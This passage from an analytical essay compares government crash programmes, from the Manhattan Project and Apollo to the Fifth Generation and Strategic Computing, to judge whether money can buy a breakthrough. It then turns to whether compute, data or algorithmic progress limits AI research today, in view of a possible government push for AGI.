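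In Nelson's fighter example, the Air Force tests several prototypes and finishes one. Groves and Oppenheimer did better by joining the competing methods into a single production line, which Lenfle thinks very probably saved the uranium bomb. The thermal diffusion plant cost about $16 million, less than 1 per cent of the total, but it was so useful only because the project already had two enormous factories for it to feed.

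Haste also hurt the technical work. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States used engineering methods that had existed all along to build working centrifuges, which were about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives. Ord attributes the wartime failure to teams settling on a basic design too early and then only tinkering with it. Even with enough money to run several methods, as Groves had, a rushed team can give up on the best one.

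### The switch to implosion

The plutonium bomb nearly failed. A nuclear bomb has to bring its material together before a stray neutron starts the reaction. Otherwise the material heats up and blows itself apart with little force. Los Alamos planned to do this by firing one piece into another down a gun barrel. Most of the early effort went into a plutonium gun, because a uranium gun would then need only minor changes. A small group under Seth Neddermeyer worked on a back-up called implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium crush it.

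In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in the tiny samples the laboratory had been studying, which came from a particle accelerator. In a reactor, some plutonium-239 absorbs an extra neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which readily splits spontaneously, and chemists had no practical way to remove it. No gun could fire two pieces of this plutonium together fast enough to keep the chain reaction from starting too early, so on July 17 the project's leaders gave up on the plutonium gun. They were spending almost $400 million on a plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, and had no workable design for a bomb that could use its plutonium.

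At that point an implosion weapon "looked like a long shot", in the words of the Department of Energy's history. The explosives had to compress the plutonium evenly from every side, or it would squirt out where the pressure was lowest. Neddermeyer had struggled to achieve this. The mathematician John von Neumann, on a visit in late 1943, had suggested that a much faster and more powerful implosion would be more even and need less plutonium. To turn this into a weapon, the laboratory's scientists had to study how metals flow under extreme pressure, a field in which they had less experience than in nuclear physics. They also had to develop explosive "lenses" to shape the shock wave, detonators that fired together, and a device to release neutrons at the right instant.

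Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around the problem in two weeks. His staff tried several solutions to each part at once and froze the design around the end of February 1945. They tested it on July 16, one day short of a year after the gun's cancellation.

The Manhattan Project needed scientific breakthroughs as well as engineering. When Groves took over in 1942, no one had shown that implosion was feasible. Ord divides the work of building a bomb into "insight", where a few talented people can make sudden progress, and "grind", where money and labour produce steady progress. He classes implosion firmly as insight, and doubts that it would have been ready in time without von Neumann, Edward Teller and the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky. Scientific work made up about 8 per cent of the project's cost, and more money could not have produced another von Neumann by 1944. Ord also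 suggests that the leaders might have abandoned plutonium altogether if they had known about the plutonium problem at the start, which would mean they built the harder bomb partly because they had underestimated its difficulty.

But the date of the first usable bomb didn't depend on implosion. In August 1944 Groves promised a uranium gun bomb by August 1, 1945, and one or two more by the end of that year. The gun bomb was ready roughly on time, and the Air Force dropped it on Hiroshima on August 6. Because Groves had paid for two materials and two designs, America would still have had an atomic bomb about three weeks after the date of the first test even if no one had worked out how to make implosion work, though it would have had far fewer of them.

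### How many years the bomb project saved

The MAUD Committee's forecast helps show how far money can speed up a project. The American uranium plants cost more than 40 times what the committee had expected, and the bomb still arrived more than a year and a half after the committee's date for the first material. Most of the extra money went on difficulties the committee hadn't foreseen.

Any estimate of the time saved needs a realistic alternative for comparison. Continuing to spend $5 million a year, as the United States did before September 1942, isn't one, because the plants alone would have taken over 270 years to pay for. Lenfle argues that managers without a war to win would probably have done more basic research first, which would have delayed the bomb by years, but he doesn't say how many.

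Other countries' bomb programmes offer a rough guide to how long the American one might have taken. The Soviet Union began its all-out effort just after Hiroshima and tested a bomb four years later, in 1949. Ord reports that spying is often thought to have saved it one or two years, which implies five or six years without spies. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, just under six years later. If an American programme starting in September 1942 had taken five or six years, it would have produced a bomb in late 1947 or 1948, two to three years after the real one.

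These comparisons are biased in both directions. The Soviet Union was rebuilding after a devastating war and was short of uranium, and Britain had much less money than America, so both would have been slower than the United States even if they had tried equally hard. But both knew that a bomb was possible, which was especially valuable because their governments could be confident that the money wouldn't be wasted. British scientists had also worked at Los Alamos. A careful American programme in the 1940s would have had no such help, and Congress might have cut its budget at the first serious setback. Three to five years seems a reasonable guess for the time saved, but the evidence doesn't rule out ten.

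The wartime efforts are even harder to compare. All five major powers had some kind of atomic programme, but only the American one produced a bomb before the war ended. Japan had about 100 researchers, and the Soviet Union had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. Germany started early, and in April 1942 its physicists were three months ahead of the Americans in showing that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed. They never reached the industrial stage, and Wellerstein considers that failure more important than any gap in their understanding. But besides lacking money, they had lost many of their best colleagues to Nazi persecution, wrongly rejected graphite as a reactor material after a bad measurement, and depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging.

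We also cannot estimate λ, the parallelisation penalty, from these figures. Spending rose more than a hundredfold after September 1942, but the work changed at the same time from laboratory research to building factories. To measure λ, we would need to see the same job done at two levels of effort.

### How Apollo reached the Moon in eight years

When Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing before the end of the decade, only one American had been to space, on a 15-minute flight. But engineers already had the outlines of most of the technology. They had built long-range missiles, the engine for a Moon rocket had been in development since the 1950s, and the MIT laboratory that designed Apollo's guidance system had already designed one for the Polaris submarine missile. The physics of the journey had been known for centuries. Engineers still didn't know whether people could work in space for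 more than a week, whether two spacecraft could meet in orbit, or whether the Moon's surface would hold a lander's weight.

NASA also had to decide how to reach the Moon. The simplest plan was to land one large spacecraft there and fly it home, but this needed a rocket bigger than the Saturn V that NASA eventually built. Wernher von Braun's rocket team preferred to launch the spacecraft in pieces on two Saturn Vs and assemble it in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, campaigned for lunar-orbit rendezvous, in which the main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small, light lander took two astronauts down to the surface and back.

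The plan saved weight, because anything that lands on the Moon needs fuel to slow down and more to take off again, and the rocket has to lift all that fuel from Earth. By leaving the heat shield and the fuel for the trip home in lunar orbit, NASA could do the whole mission with one Saturn V. But if the lander failed to meet the main ship, its crew would die 380,000 kilometres from help, and in 1962 no two spacecraft had ever met in orbit. Von Braun came round to the plan that June, and NASA announced it in July, almost 14 months after Kennedy's speech.

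Money could do little to shorten those 14 months, and NASA couldn't order the lander until they were over. But money did help make the choice safe, because it let NASA run two programmes at once instead of one after the other. While contractors built the Apollo hardware, astronauts in NASA's separate Gemini programme practised rendezvous and long flights close to Earth in 1965 and 1966.

The Saturn V was the largest item in the budget, at $6.4 billion, about a third of the Congressional Research Service's total for Apollo. In 1962 its main engine began to destroy itself in tests because the burning fuel set up violent pressure waves, and the engineers had no theory for how to stop them. They spent more than two years setting off small bombs inside running engines to disturb the flame, and changing the plate that sprayed in the fuel until the flame steadied itself after each blast. As with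 implosion, nobody knew the answer in advance, but money helped more directly here because the team learned something from each failed engine and NASA could afford to keep destroying them.

The decision that saved the most time was probably to test all of a new rocket's stages together from the first flight. Von Braun's team usually flew the first stage with dummy stages on top, then added the real ones one at a time in later flights. In the autumn of 1963, two NASA managers, John Disher and Adelbert Tischler, told George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, that the first landing attempt would probably slip to late 1971. Mueller ordered "all-up" testing, in which even the first flight would carry every stage live, along with a working spacecraft. NASA would lose everything above the first stage if that stage failed, but a successful launch would replace several test flights.

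The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967, but the second had serious engine trouble. The third carried three astronauts around the Moon in December 1968, and the sixth launched Apollo 11, which made the first landing in July 1969. NASA managed this even though a fire that killed three astronauts in January 1967 had delayed crewed flights by more than a year and a half. The landing came about two years earlier than Disher and Tischler had forecast, and all-up testing probably explains much of the difference.

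Mueller's shortcut of all-up testing depended on very expensive ground testing. NASA had built giant stands and fired each Saturn V stage on them before launch. The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, also flew with all its stages live, but all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972 failed. Soviet engineers had never fired its complete first stage, with its 30 engines, on the ground because they had no test stand for it.

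The Soviet programme is otherwise a poor measure of how long a cheaper Apollo would have taken. Soviet leaders didn't commit to a Moon landing until 1964, and they divided the work between rival design bureaus. The chief designer, Sergei Korolev, died in 1966. The leaders also had much less reason to continue once the Americans had landed.

Before Kennedy's speech, NASA planned to land people on the Moon some time after 1970 but had no budget for it. Apollo therefore saved at least a few years, and could have saved as much as several decades, since no other country has landed anyone on the Moon. Without Apollo, there might have been no landing programme to speed up, because nobody else wanted one enough to pay for it.

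### Testing the official explanation

The Congressional Research Service compared the two programmes with the less successful energy research of the 1970s to judge whether a similar effort could solve America's energy problems. Apart from funding, it found three differences: the bomb and Apollo responded to a threat from a foreign rival, they had one clear goal, and the government was the only customer. Its list doesn't include mature science, which Levin and Maas's argument depends on.

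Groves could be so wasteful because he had a single customer with no interest in profit. Brookings puts the average cost of the four bombs and test devices built by August 1945 at $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, and no commercial product could have survived that cost. A clear goal also helped managers decide what to leave out. Kennedy had asked only for people to land on the Moon and come home, so NASA could choose a tiny lander that was little use for building a base there.

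These conditions didn't guarantee success. The German bomb project and the Soviet Moon programme each had a clear goal, a government customer and a powerful rival, and both failed. Germany could also have found the money, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. The Congressional Research Service compared only three programmes, and with so few cases almost any difference between them can look like the cause.

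Urgency by itself also had a limited effect. Scientists warned Roosevelt about a German bomb in 1939, but the government spent very little for three years. Officials began to spend heavily only after the British had given them a believable estimate of what a bomb would take. Kennedy was able to propose a Moon landing six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first human in space in April 1961 because engineers could already describe the machines they would need.

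That makes mature science the most important addition to the list, even if the science is unfinished. In 1942 and in 1961, the experts could name most of the remaining problems and suggest more than one answer to each. They could also tell quickly when an answer was wrong. About three months of measurements ruled out the plutonium gun, and a rocket engine that blew up on its stand had clearly failed. Managers could then move people and money to something else while there was still time.

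## Programmes where money did not bring the breakthrough

In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to look for a cure for cancer. He wanted the same kind of concentrated effort that had produced the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. Over the next three decades American and Japanese officials also put large sums into energy, computing and medical research. These programmes usually produced something useful, but seldom what officials had asked for and hardly ever on time.

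### The war on cancer

A 1970 resolution in Congress called for conquering cancer by 1976, the country's two-hundredth birthday. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and the National Cancer Institute's budget grew from about $230 million to about $760 million in five years.

Doctors could already cure some cancers, including many cases of Hodgkin's disease, with treatments found largely by trial and error. But nobody knew what made a normal cell turn cancerous. The institute was funding a large search for human cancer viruses because some viruses cause tumours in chickens and mice. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, warned that an all-out effort at that stage would be like trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

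Spiegelman was right. The US cancer death rate was still rising in 1976 and, adjusted for age, didn't peak until 1991. But also in 1976, Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues traced the cancer gene in a chicken virus back to a normal chicken gene. Their result pointed biologists towards damage in a cell's own genes, and researchers hunting for cancer viruses had supplied some of the tools. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug designed to block the product of one such damaged gene, won approval in 2001, 25 years after the target date. The death rate has since fallen to about a third below its peak, though much of the decline came from people giving up smoking and from earlier detection.

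### Energy research after the oil shock

Nixon invoked Apollo and the Manhattan Project again in November 1973, a few weeks after Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States, when he announced Project Independence, a plan for the country to meet its own energy needs by 1980. From 1975 to 1980 the government spent about $7 billion a year (in 2008 dollars) on energy research, as much as it had spent on Apollo in an average year, according to the Congressional Research Service. But because the economy had grown, energy research peaked at only 0.1 per cent of GDP, against 0.4 per cent for Apollo.

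The science behind new energy sources was better understood than the science of cancer. German factories, for example, had made motor fuel from coal during the Second World War. But Groves could supply the army with a bomb at any price, whereas drivers and power companies would buy a new fuel only if it was about as cheap as oil. The government also had several goals at once. The Congressional Research Service lists a wider range of energy sources, commercial success and a cleaner environment. Making petrol from coal adds an energy source but makes it harder to get a cleaner environment.

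In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to back large plants that private companies considered too risky. It was meant to bring production to 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Then the price of oil fell from about $35 a barrel in 1981 to less than $15 in 1986, and the government closed the corporation that year. Environmental problems and the Reagan administration's lack of support also contributed to the closure. A plant in North Dakota, built with a separate federal loan guarantee, turned coal into gas much as its designers had intended, but its owners defaulted on $1.5 billion of loans the year after it opened.

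The United States imported about 37 per cent of its oil in 1980, slightly more than in 1973. Federal research in the 1970s on shale drilling and solar cells helped two industries, but they became large only in this century.

### Doubling the NIH budget

In 1998 Congress set out to double the budget of the National Institutes of Health within five years, and it did, from $13.7 billion to about $27 billion in 2003. The goal was easy to meet on time because it only required spending money. Congress set no target for results, such as curing a particular disease by 2003, that could be used to judge the spending.

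Research also became more expensive in those years, so the real increase was only about two-thirds. Universities hired scientists and built laboratories as though the growth would continue. After 2003 the budget rose more slowly than research costs, but the new scientists still needed grants. The share of applications the NIH funded fell from nearly one in three to about one in five by 2006. Young researchers suffered most, because a scientist takes most of a decade to train and those who started during the boom were looking for their first grants after it ended.

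The doubling paid for a great deal of research. Nobody had specified a breakthrough it should produce, so it would be wrong to call it a failed attempt at one. But it is a warning about what can happen when a short burst of money ends.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge as well as process data. Shapiro (1992) recalled in *Report*, an evaluation written as the project was ending, that MITI wanted integrated hardware and software for the main computer applications of the 1990s and wanted to answer the accusation that Japan lived off imported knowledge. Roland and Shiman (2002) add in *Strategic Computing*, a history of the American response, that the wish for machine translation was a large part of the motive.

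MITI spent ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) on the project, which employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa (1993) in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. The project's leaders committed almost entirely to logic programming, in which a person gives the computer facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, if it is told that Tokyo is in Japan and Japan is in Asia, and has a rule about places inside other places, it can deduce that Tokyo is in Asia. In *Aim of the Project*, the leaders called this kind of inference the "kernel function" of future knowledge processing. They chose the logic language Prolog as their starting point, as San José State University notes, while American AI researchers mostly used LISP.

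The engineers did build the machines, the largest of which had 512 processors. The IPSJ Computer Museum calls the result the world's fastest and largest computer for processing knowledge. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, was impressed by the gains from running so many processors in parallel and by the use of logic as a single framework for designing both machines and software.

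But a computer that deduces things quickly still needs facts to reason from. People know an enormous number of ordinary facts that they have never written down, and logic programming gave the engineers no practical way to collect them. Their specialised hardware also lost much of its advantage as ordinary processors improved. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* reports that MITI gave the software away and still found little demand.

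Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that critics were wrong to expect commercial results from the project because its main purpose was basic research for the benefit of the whole world. This defence fits the second aim Shapiro recalled but not the first, since systems for the major applications of the next decade would have needed users. It also does not address the technical mistake. MITI chose one route to machine intelligence and designed its hardware around it, whereas Groves had paid for several routes to bomb material.

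### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The Fifth Generation worried Americans far more than it needed to. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, co-wrote a 1983 book warning that the United States would fall behind without a similar effort, and many in Congress wanted a response to Japan. The response came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that had funded the forerunner of the internet. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent an extra $1 billion pursuing what it called machine intelligence.

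DARPA's plan for the programme, *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. It promised three military products: a vehicle that could scout by itself, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders manage naval battles. Its timelines ran to 1993.

DARPA's officials thought the time was right because chips, parallel computers and AI software had all improved at once. They were most excited by expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules gathered from human specialists. A medical one might contain hundreds of rules linking symptoms to infections. DARPA wrote that some expert systems could already analyse a situation as well as capable people, and it planned to make them bigger and faster. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second. The scout vehicle would need about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000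 per second, and a general-purpose system was supposed to reach 30,000 rules at 12,000 per second.

Nobody had shown that a system with 30,000 rules would have the common sense that one with 2,000 lacked, though numbers like these made the plan look like engineering. Groves's physicists weren't sure how much plutonium a bomb needed, but their theory implied that some amount would explode.

According to Roland and Shiman, the dates came from experts' estimates of what their fields could achieve in five or ten years with enough money. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, had wanted to improve the underlying technology and then see what it made possible, and a draft from July 1983 stated that success would depend on breakthroughs. But Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, believed that Congress would pay only for specific products with deadlines, so Kahn asked the experts for estimates and turned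 them into the time lines. Most of these experts belonged to the research community that DARPA already funded. They may well have been sincere, but many of them could expect to share the budget whose results they were forecasting.

The general-purpose expert system never appeared. DARPA gave the job of building it to Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two young companies that Feigenbaum had helped to found. Each company made useful components but couldn't get them to work together as planned. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist, took over DARPA's computing office. He had argued that AI had no general principles yet, only clever programs for particular tasks, and he told both companies not to expect further support. Engineers on the military projects had to write narrower software of their own.

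The vehicle had a different problem. Like Groves, DARPA's managers started on the final product while the research was still going on. Martin Marietta, the aerospace company building the vehicle, had to demonstrate it at least once a year, but the new vision software it was counting on wasn't ready. Its engineers instead used whatever would get them through the next demonstration. Shadows, low autumn sun and dirt tracked onto the tarmac all confused the vehicle's cameras. One of its road-following programs was designed for flat ground, and another could handle hills but not bends.

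In November 1987 the vehicle reached 20 kilometres an hour on a road, as its schedule required, and steered around plastic dustbins. The original plan had called for speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour across open country. A review panel met the next day, and one of its members, the roboticist Takeo Kanade, complained that much of the company's effort went into shopping for existing techniques just to put on a demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988.

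The pilot's assistant got closer. In a March 1988 simulation, it dealt with a stuck fuel valve and planned a new mission, but it needed three hours to work through 30 minutes of flight. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* points out that the team was then on schedule, because it expected much faster computers within a few years. Even so, the Air Force never got a finished system. The Navy did better, with two expert systems that helped its planners.

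Speech recognition was one of the clearest successes. DARPA asked for a program that could follow continuous speech from any speaker with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and its researchers delivered one. They used statistics to estimate which words were most likely to have produced a series of sounds, and which words tend to follow one another. Faster computers made this method work better, but they helped computer vision much less, because researchers had no reliable method for working out what was in a picture.

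In the late 1980s, 0.4 per cent of American GDP was about $20 billion a year, or 200 times what DARPA was spending, so Strategic Computing can't show that an effort on the scale of Apollo would have failed. Later events are better evidence of whether more money would have helped. Gwern observes in *ARPA and SCI* that computing power eventually exceeded DARPA's target about a millionfold, but expert systems couldn't make use of it. As programmers added rules, the number of combinations to consider became unmanageable, and they never found a practical way to write down everything a human expert knows.

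Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that people write, later succeeded where expert systems had failed. Roland and Shiman mention in passing that Strategic Computing had "discounted" them. Even if DARPA had backed them, the computers of the 1980s would have been far too slow for the neural networks in use today. A budget 200 times larger would probably just have paid for many more expert systems.

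### The programmes compared

The table adds the Manhattan Project and Apollo for contrast. Money is in dollars of the time unless marked.

| Programme | Goal and date | Public money | Main gap at the start | Result by the date | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | An atomic bomb during the war | $2.2 billion | Amount of material needed; how to produce it | Bombs in 1945 | Nuclear power, a much larger arsenal |
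| Apollo | A Moon landing by the end of 1969 | $19.4 billion | Meeting in orbit; a large enough rocket | Landing in July 1969 | Five more landings by 1972 |
| War on cancer | Conquest of cancer by 1976 | Annual budget up from $0.23 billion to $0.76 billion | What makes a cell cancerous | Death rate still rising | Cancer genes, targeted drugs |
| Energy research | Ability to do without foreign energy by 1980 | $40 billion in 1975–80 (2008 dollars) | A product that could compete with oil | Oil imports slightly higher than in 1973 | Help for shale gas and solar power |
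| Fifth Generation | Knowledge-processing computers by about 1992 | ¥54 billion (about $0.4 billion) | How to give a machine enough knowledge | Fast machines, few users | Trained engineers, research on parallel computing |
| Strategic Computing | Machine intelligence and three military products by 1993 | $1 billion | A method that improved with scale | Good speech recognition, no general machine intelligence | Parallel computing, early work on self-driving cars |
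| NIH doubling | Twice the budget by 2003 | Annual budget up from $13.7 billion to $27 billion | No scientific target | Budget doubled | More research, then a shortage of grants |

The column on gaps is more useful than spending for telling the successes from the rest. Groves and NASA had possible answers to build and test, whereas in 1971 nobody could have listed the components of a cure for cancer. Spending doesn't separate the two groups, since the Manhattan Project cost less in total, after inflation, than six years of energy research.

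### What the programmes paid for in the end

Supporters of these programmes say critics judge them too early. John Alic argued in *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, that it would be misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure. Its goals had to change as researchers learned more, and new military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field. But Alic saw few civilian benefits at the time. Thinking Machines, the company behind the programme's best-known parallel computer, had sold 90 per cent of its machines to federal agencies and defence contractors before going bankrupt.

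The list looks better now. Gwern traces today's self-driving cars back through DARPA's robot races of the 2000s to the clumsy vehicles of the 1980s. DARPA also paid for MOSIS, a service that let students and researchers email a chip design and get a working chip back within two months for a few hundred dollars. It made chips for up to 1,880 projects a year, and some of those projects contributed to early graphics processors. MOSIS had started before Strategic Computing, without any promise of machine intelligence.

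The American military used DART, a planning program that came out of Strategic Computing, to organise its transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, said that DART had repaid 30 years of AI funding within months. His claim is hard to judge because, as Gwern remarks, such a return could equally reflect how expensive wars are, how badly the military had planned its transport before, or how little DARPA had spent on AI.

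The case for funding medical research is stronger. Ekaterina Cleary and colleagues at Bentley University found in 2018 that NIH-funded work had contributed to the science behind all 210 new drugs approved in the United States from 2010 to 2016. Much of that work was basic research on the drugs' biological targets, often done decades earlier.

All of this is a good argument for spending public money on research, but it doesn't show that a government can buy a particular result by a particular date. The war on cancer may have brought imatinib forward by ten years, or by none, and we can't tell which without knowing what biologists would have done on a smaller budget. But Congress wanted a cure by 1976, and no amount of money available in 1971 could have delivered it. An excellent chip service and a generation of well-trained engineers would not be enough for a government that needs AGI before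 a rival gets it.

The benefits also tended to come from areas the planners hadn't chosen. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with virtually no financial support while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI. Networking had stayed out of Strategic Computing until the late 1980s because the DARPA manager in charge of networking preferred to keep it separate. But the web depended on the internet, which DARPA and other agencies had been funding since the 1960s. The public money that mattered here was those two decades of steady funding, which came with no deadline for inventing the web.

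### Why the successes are easier to remember

Hardly anyone outside computing has heard of Strategic Computing, unlike the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and DARPA has done little to change that. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA's directors never mention the programme when they list the agency's successes to Congress, although perhaps 85 per cent of what the agency attempts fails. They add that Congress never asked for a proper account of what the $1 billion had achieved.

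This produces selection bias, which means drawing conclusions from a sample that leaves out some kinds of cases more often than others. Suppose governments have run 20 crash programmes and five have succeeded. If people remember all five successes but only three of the 15 failures, they will think the success rate is five in eight, or 63 per cent, when it is actually 25 per cent. An official who proposes "a Manhattan Project for" something is in effect assuming the higher rate.

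We can't get the real figure from the seven programmes in the table either. They are famous examples, not a random sample, and a critic of big projects can pick failures as easily as an enthusiast can pick successes. Governments also tend to start crash programmes when experts tell them a field is ready, so even a complete list would be little help in estimating the odds in a field where experts disagree.

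Levin and Maas argue that even if nine out of ten sprints for AGI are premature, the possibility of one success makes them worth taking seriously. This is a good reason for other countries to watch for an attempt, but a weaker reason to fund one, since a funder has to ask whether its own sprint is the one in ten. A premature attempt can also lead other countries to spend money in response. Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project helped to start a $1 billion American programme, and some veterans of the American programme later said that the Japanese had been heading in the wrong direction before the Americans responded.

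It is harder to judge whether a field is ready beforehand than afterwards. In 1971 Spiegelman said that cancer research wasn't ready, but other scientists disagreed and Congress had to choose between them. In 1976 DARPA withdrew all its money from speech recognition because the field seemed to be making too little progress. Within about three years, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT found that the sounds of speech were much easier to analyse than people had believed. Speech recognition later met DARPA's targets, while expert systems, the technology DARPA had been most confident about, did not.

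## What limits AI research now: computing power, people or ideas

Faster computers did little to improve DARPA's expert systems, but developers today can usually produce a more capable AI model by training a larger one on more data with more computing power. A crash programme could therefore improve models by buying more computing power and data. How much difference this would make depends on whether computing power, people or ideas are limiting research.

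### What goes into a better model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names computing power ("compute"), algorithms and data as three inputs to progress. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Researchers improve algorithms by testing ideas, which requires separate research compute. AI systems now do some of this work by writing code and running experiments.

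Companies are already increasing all of these inputs quickly. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

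### Most research money doesn't go on the final model

The training run that produces a released model is a small part of the cost of developing it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared the two costs for OpenAI in 2024, using press reports of documents shown to investors. OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on compute for research and development, excluding the cost of serving users. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, assuming, for example, that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days.

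The final runs came to about $500 million, or 9.6 per cent of the total. The rest went on experiments, basic research, unreleased models and generating training data. These figures are rough because the investor documents included projections for the last quarter of the year, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some costs over time.

Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Both published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. Because chips sit idle more often during experiments, final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

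A government that funded one enormous training run would therefore be funding the smaller part of the work. It could run fewer experiments by copying what others had learned, but perhaps not many fewer. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that a follower needs fewer experiments, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

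### How fast algorithms are improving

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same level of capability. If a model needed 90 units of compute last year and an equally good one needs 30 this year, progress was threefold. The measure also includes improvements in data, so some researchers prefer to call it software progress.

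One way to estimate algorithmic progress is to choose a level of capability and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. The trend often depends on only a few models, and the results can be absurd. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless analyst could find an improvement of about 240 million times in a year. Another way is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Anson Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed fell by about two-thirds a year. Their estimate covers pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

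Later estimates vary enormously:

- Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual improvements on small models and extrapolated to large ones.
- For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han retrained small models with the public methods and data of each year.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a group that works on AI risk, tracked the cheapest models to reach each level.
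- Ho gave a personal best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), covering every stage of training.

| Estimate | Period | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 2019–2025, small models | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | Early 2026 | 10-fold (80% range: 2 to 50) |
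| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Some of these differences are real. MIRI counts post-training, in which developers teach a finished language model to reason and carry out tasks, and most of the recent gains have come from this stage. It also measures catching up, which can take little compute because a follower can train its model on a stronger model's output. But much of the spread comes from poor data. Companies rarely publish their training compute any more, and Ho admits that the 2024 study wrongly assumed every laboratory had equally good algorithms at any given time. Correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

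Estimates of algorithmic progress vary so widely that it is hard to say how much extra compute would help. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a government that multiplied a training run's compute by ten would get a model about as good as two more years of algorithmic progress would produce. If they improve tenfold a year, it would gain one year, and if they improve 1.57-fold, about five.

### Some algorithms pay off only at large scale

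To find out which discoveries had produced the gains that Ho's team measured, Gundlach and colleagues replaced parts of a small modern language model with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together with the switch to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all today's language models, they made a 7.9-fold difference. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes brought the total to less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain Ho's team found.

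They then trained models of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Compared with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, it needed about an eighth of the compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute that a typical notable model used in 2023, which was well below what the very largest used, they put the total gain from all improvements at 3,360-fold:

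- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling
- 2.6-fold from everything else

The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore have been companies getting more out of these two old ones by training larger models. The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern models improves by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but does not improve relative to ordinary Transformers.

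This is encouraging for a programme with many chips, because the largest developers gain most from a new algorithm. But it also makes new algorithms harder to find, because the cheap tests that Nelson's example relied on may make a good method look useless, and a laboratory with little compute might discard it.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 352-fold gain relies on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM in the experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute at which they estimate that gain, and they say the result is sensitive to small errors in the trend. Their analysis also stops in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length. Ho pointed out in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data.

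Patel and Han's experiment supports that explanation. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while better model designs cut it only 3.7-fold. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think the main benefit of new designs was to let companies train very large models without the training breaking down.

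Cunningham and colleagues raise another possibility, that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. In that case a shortage of chips would slow progress less than the past suggests.

### Chips without researchers, or researchers without chips

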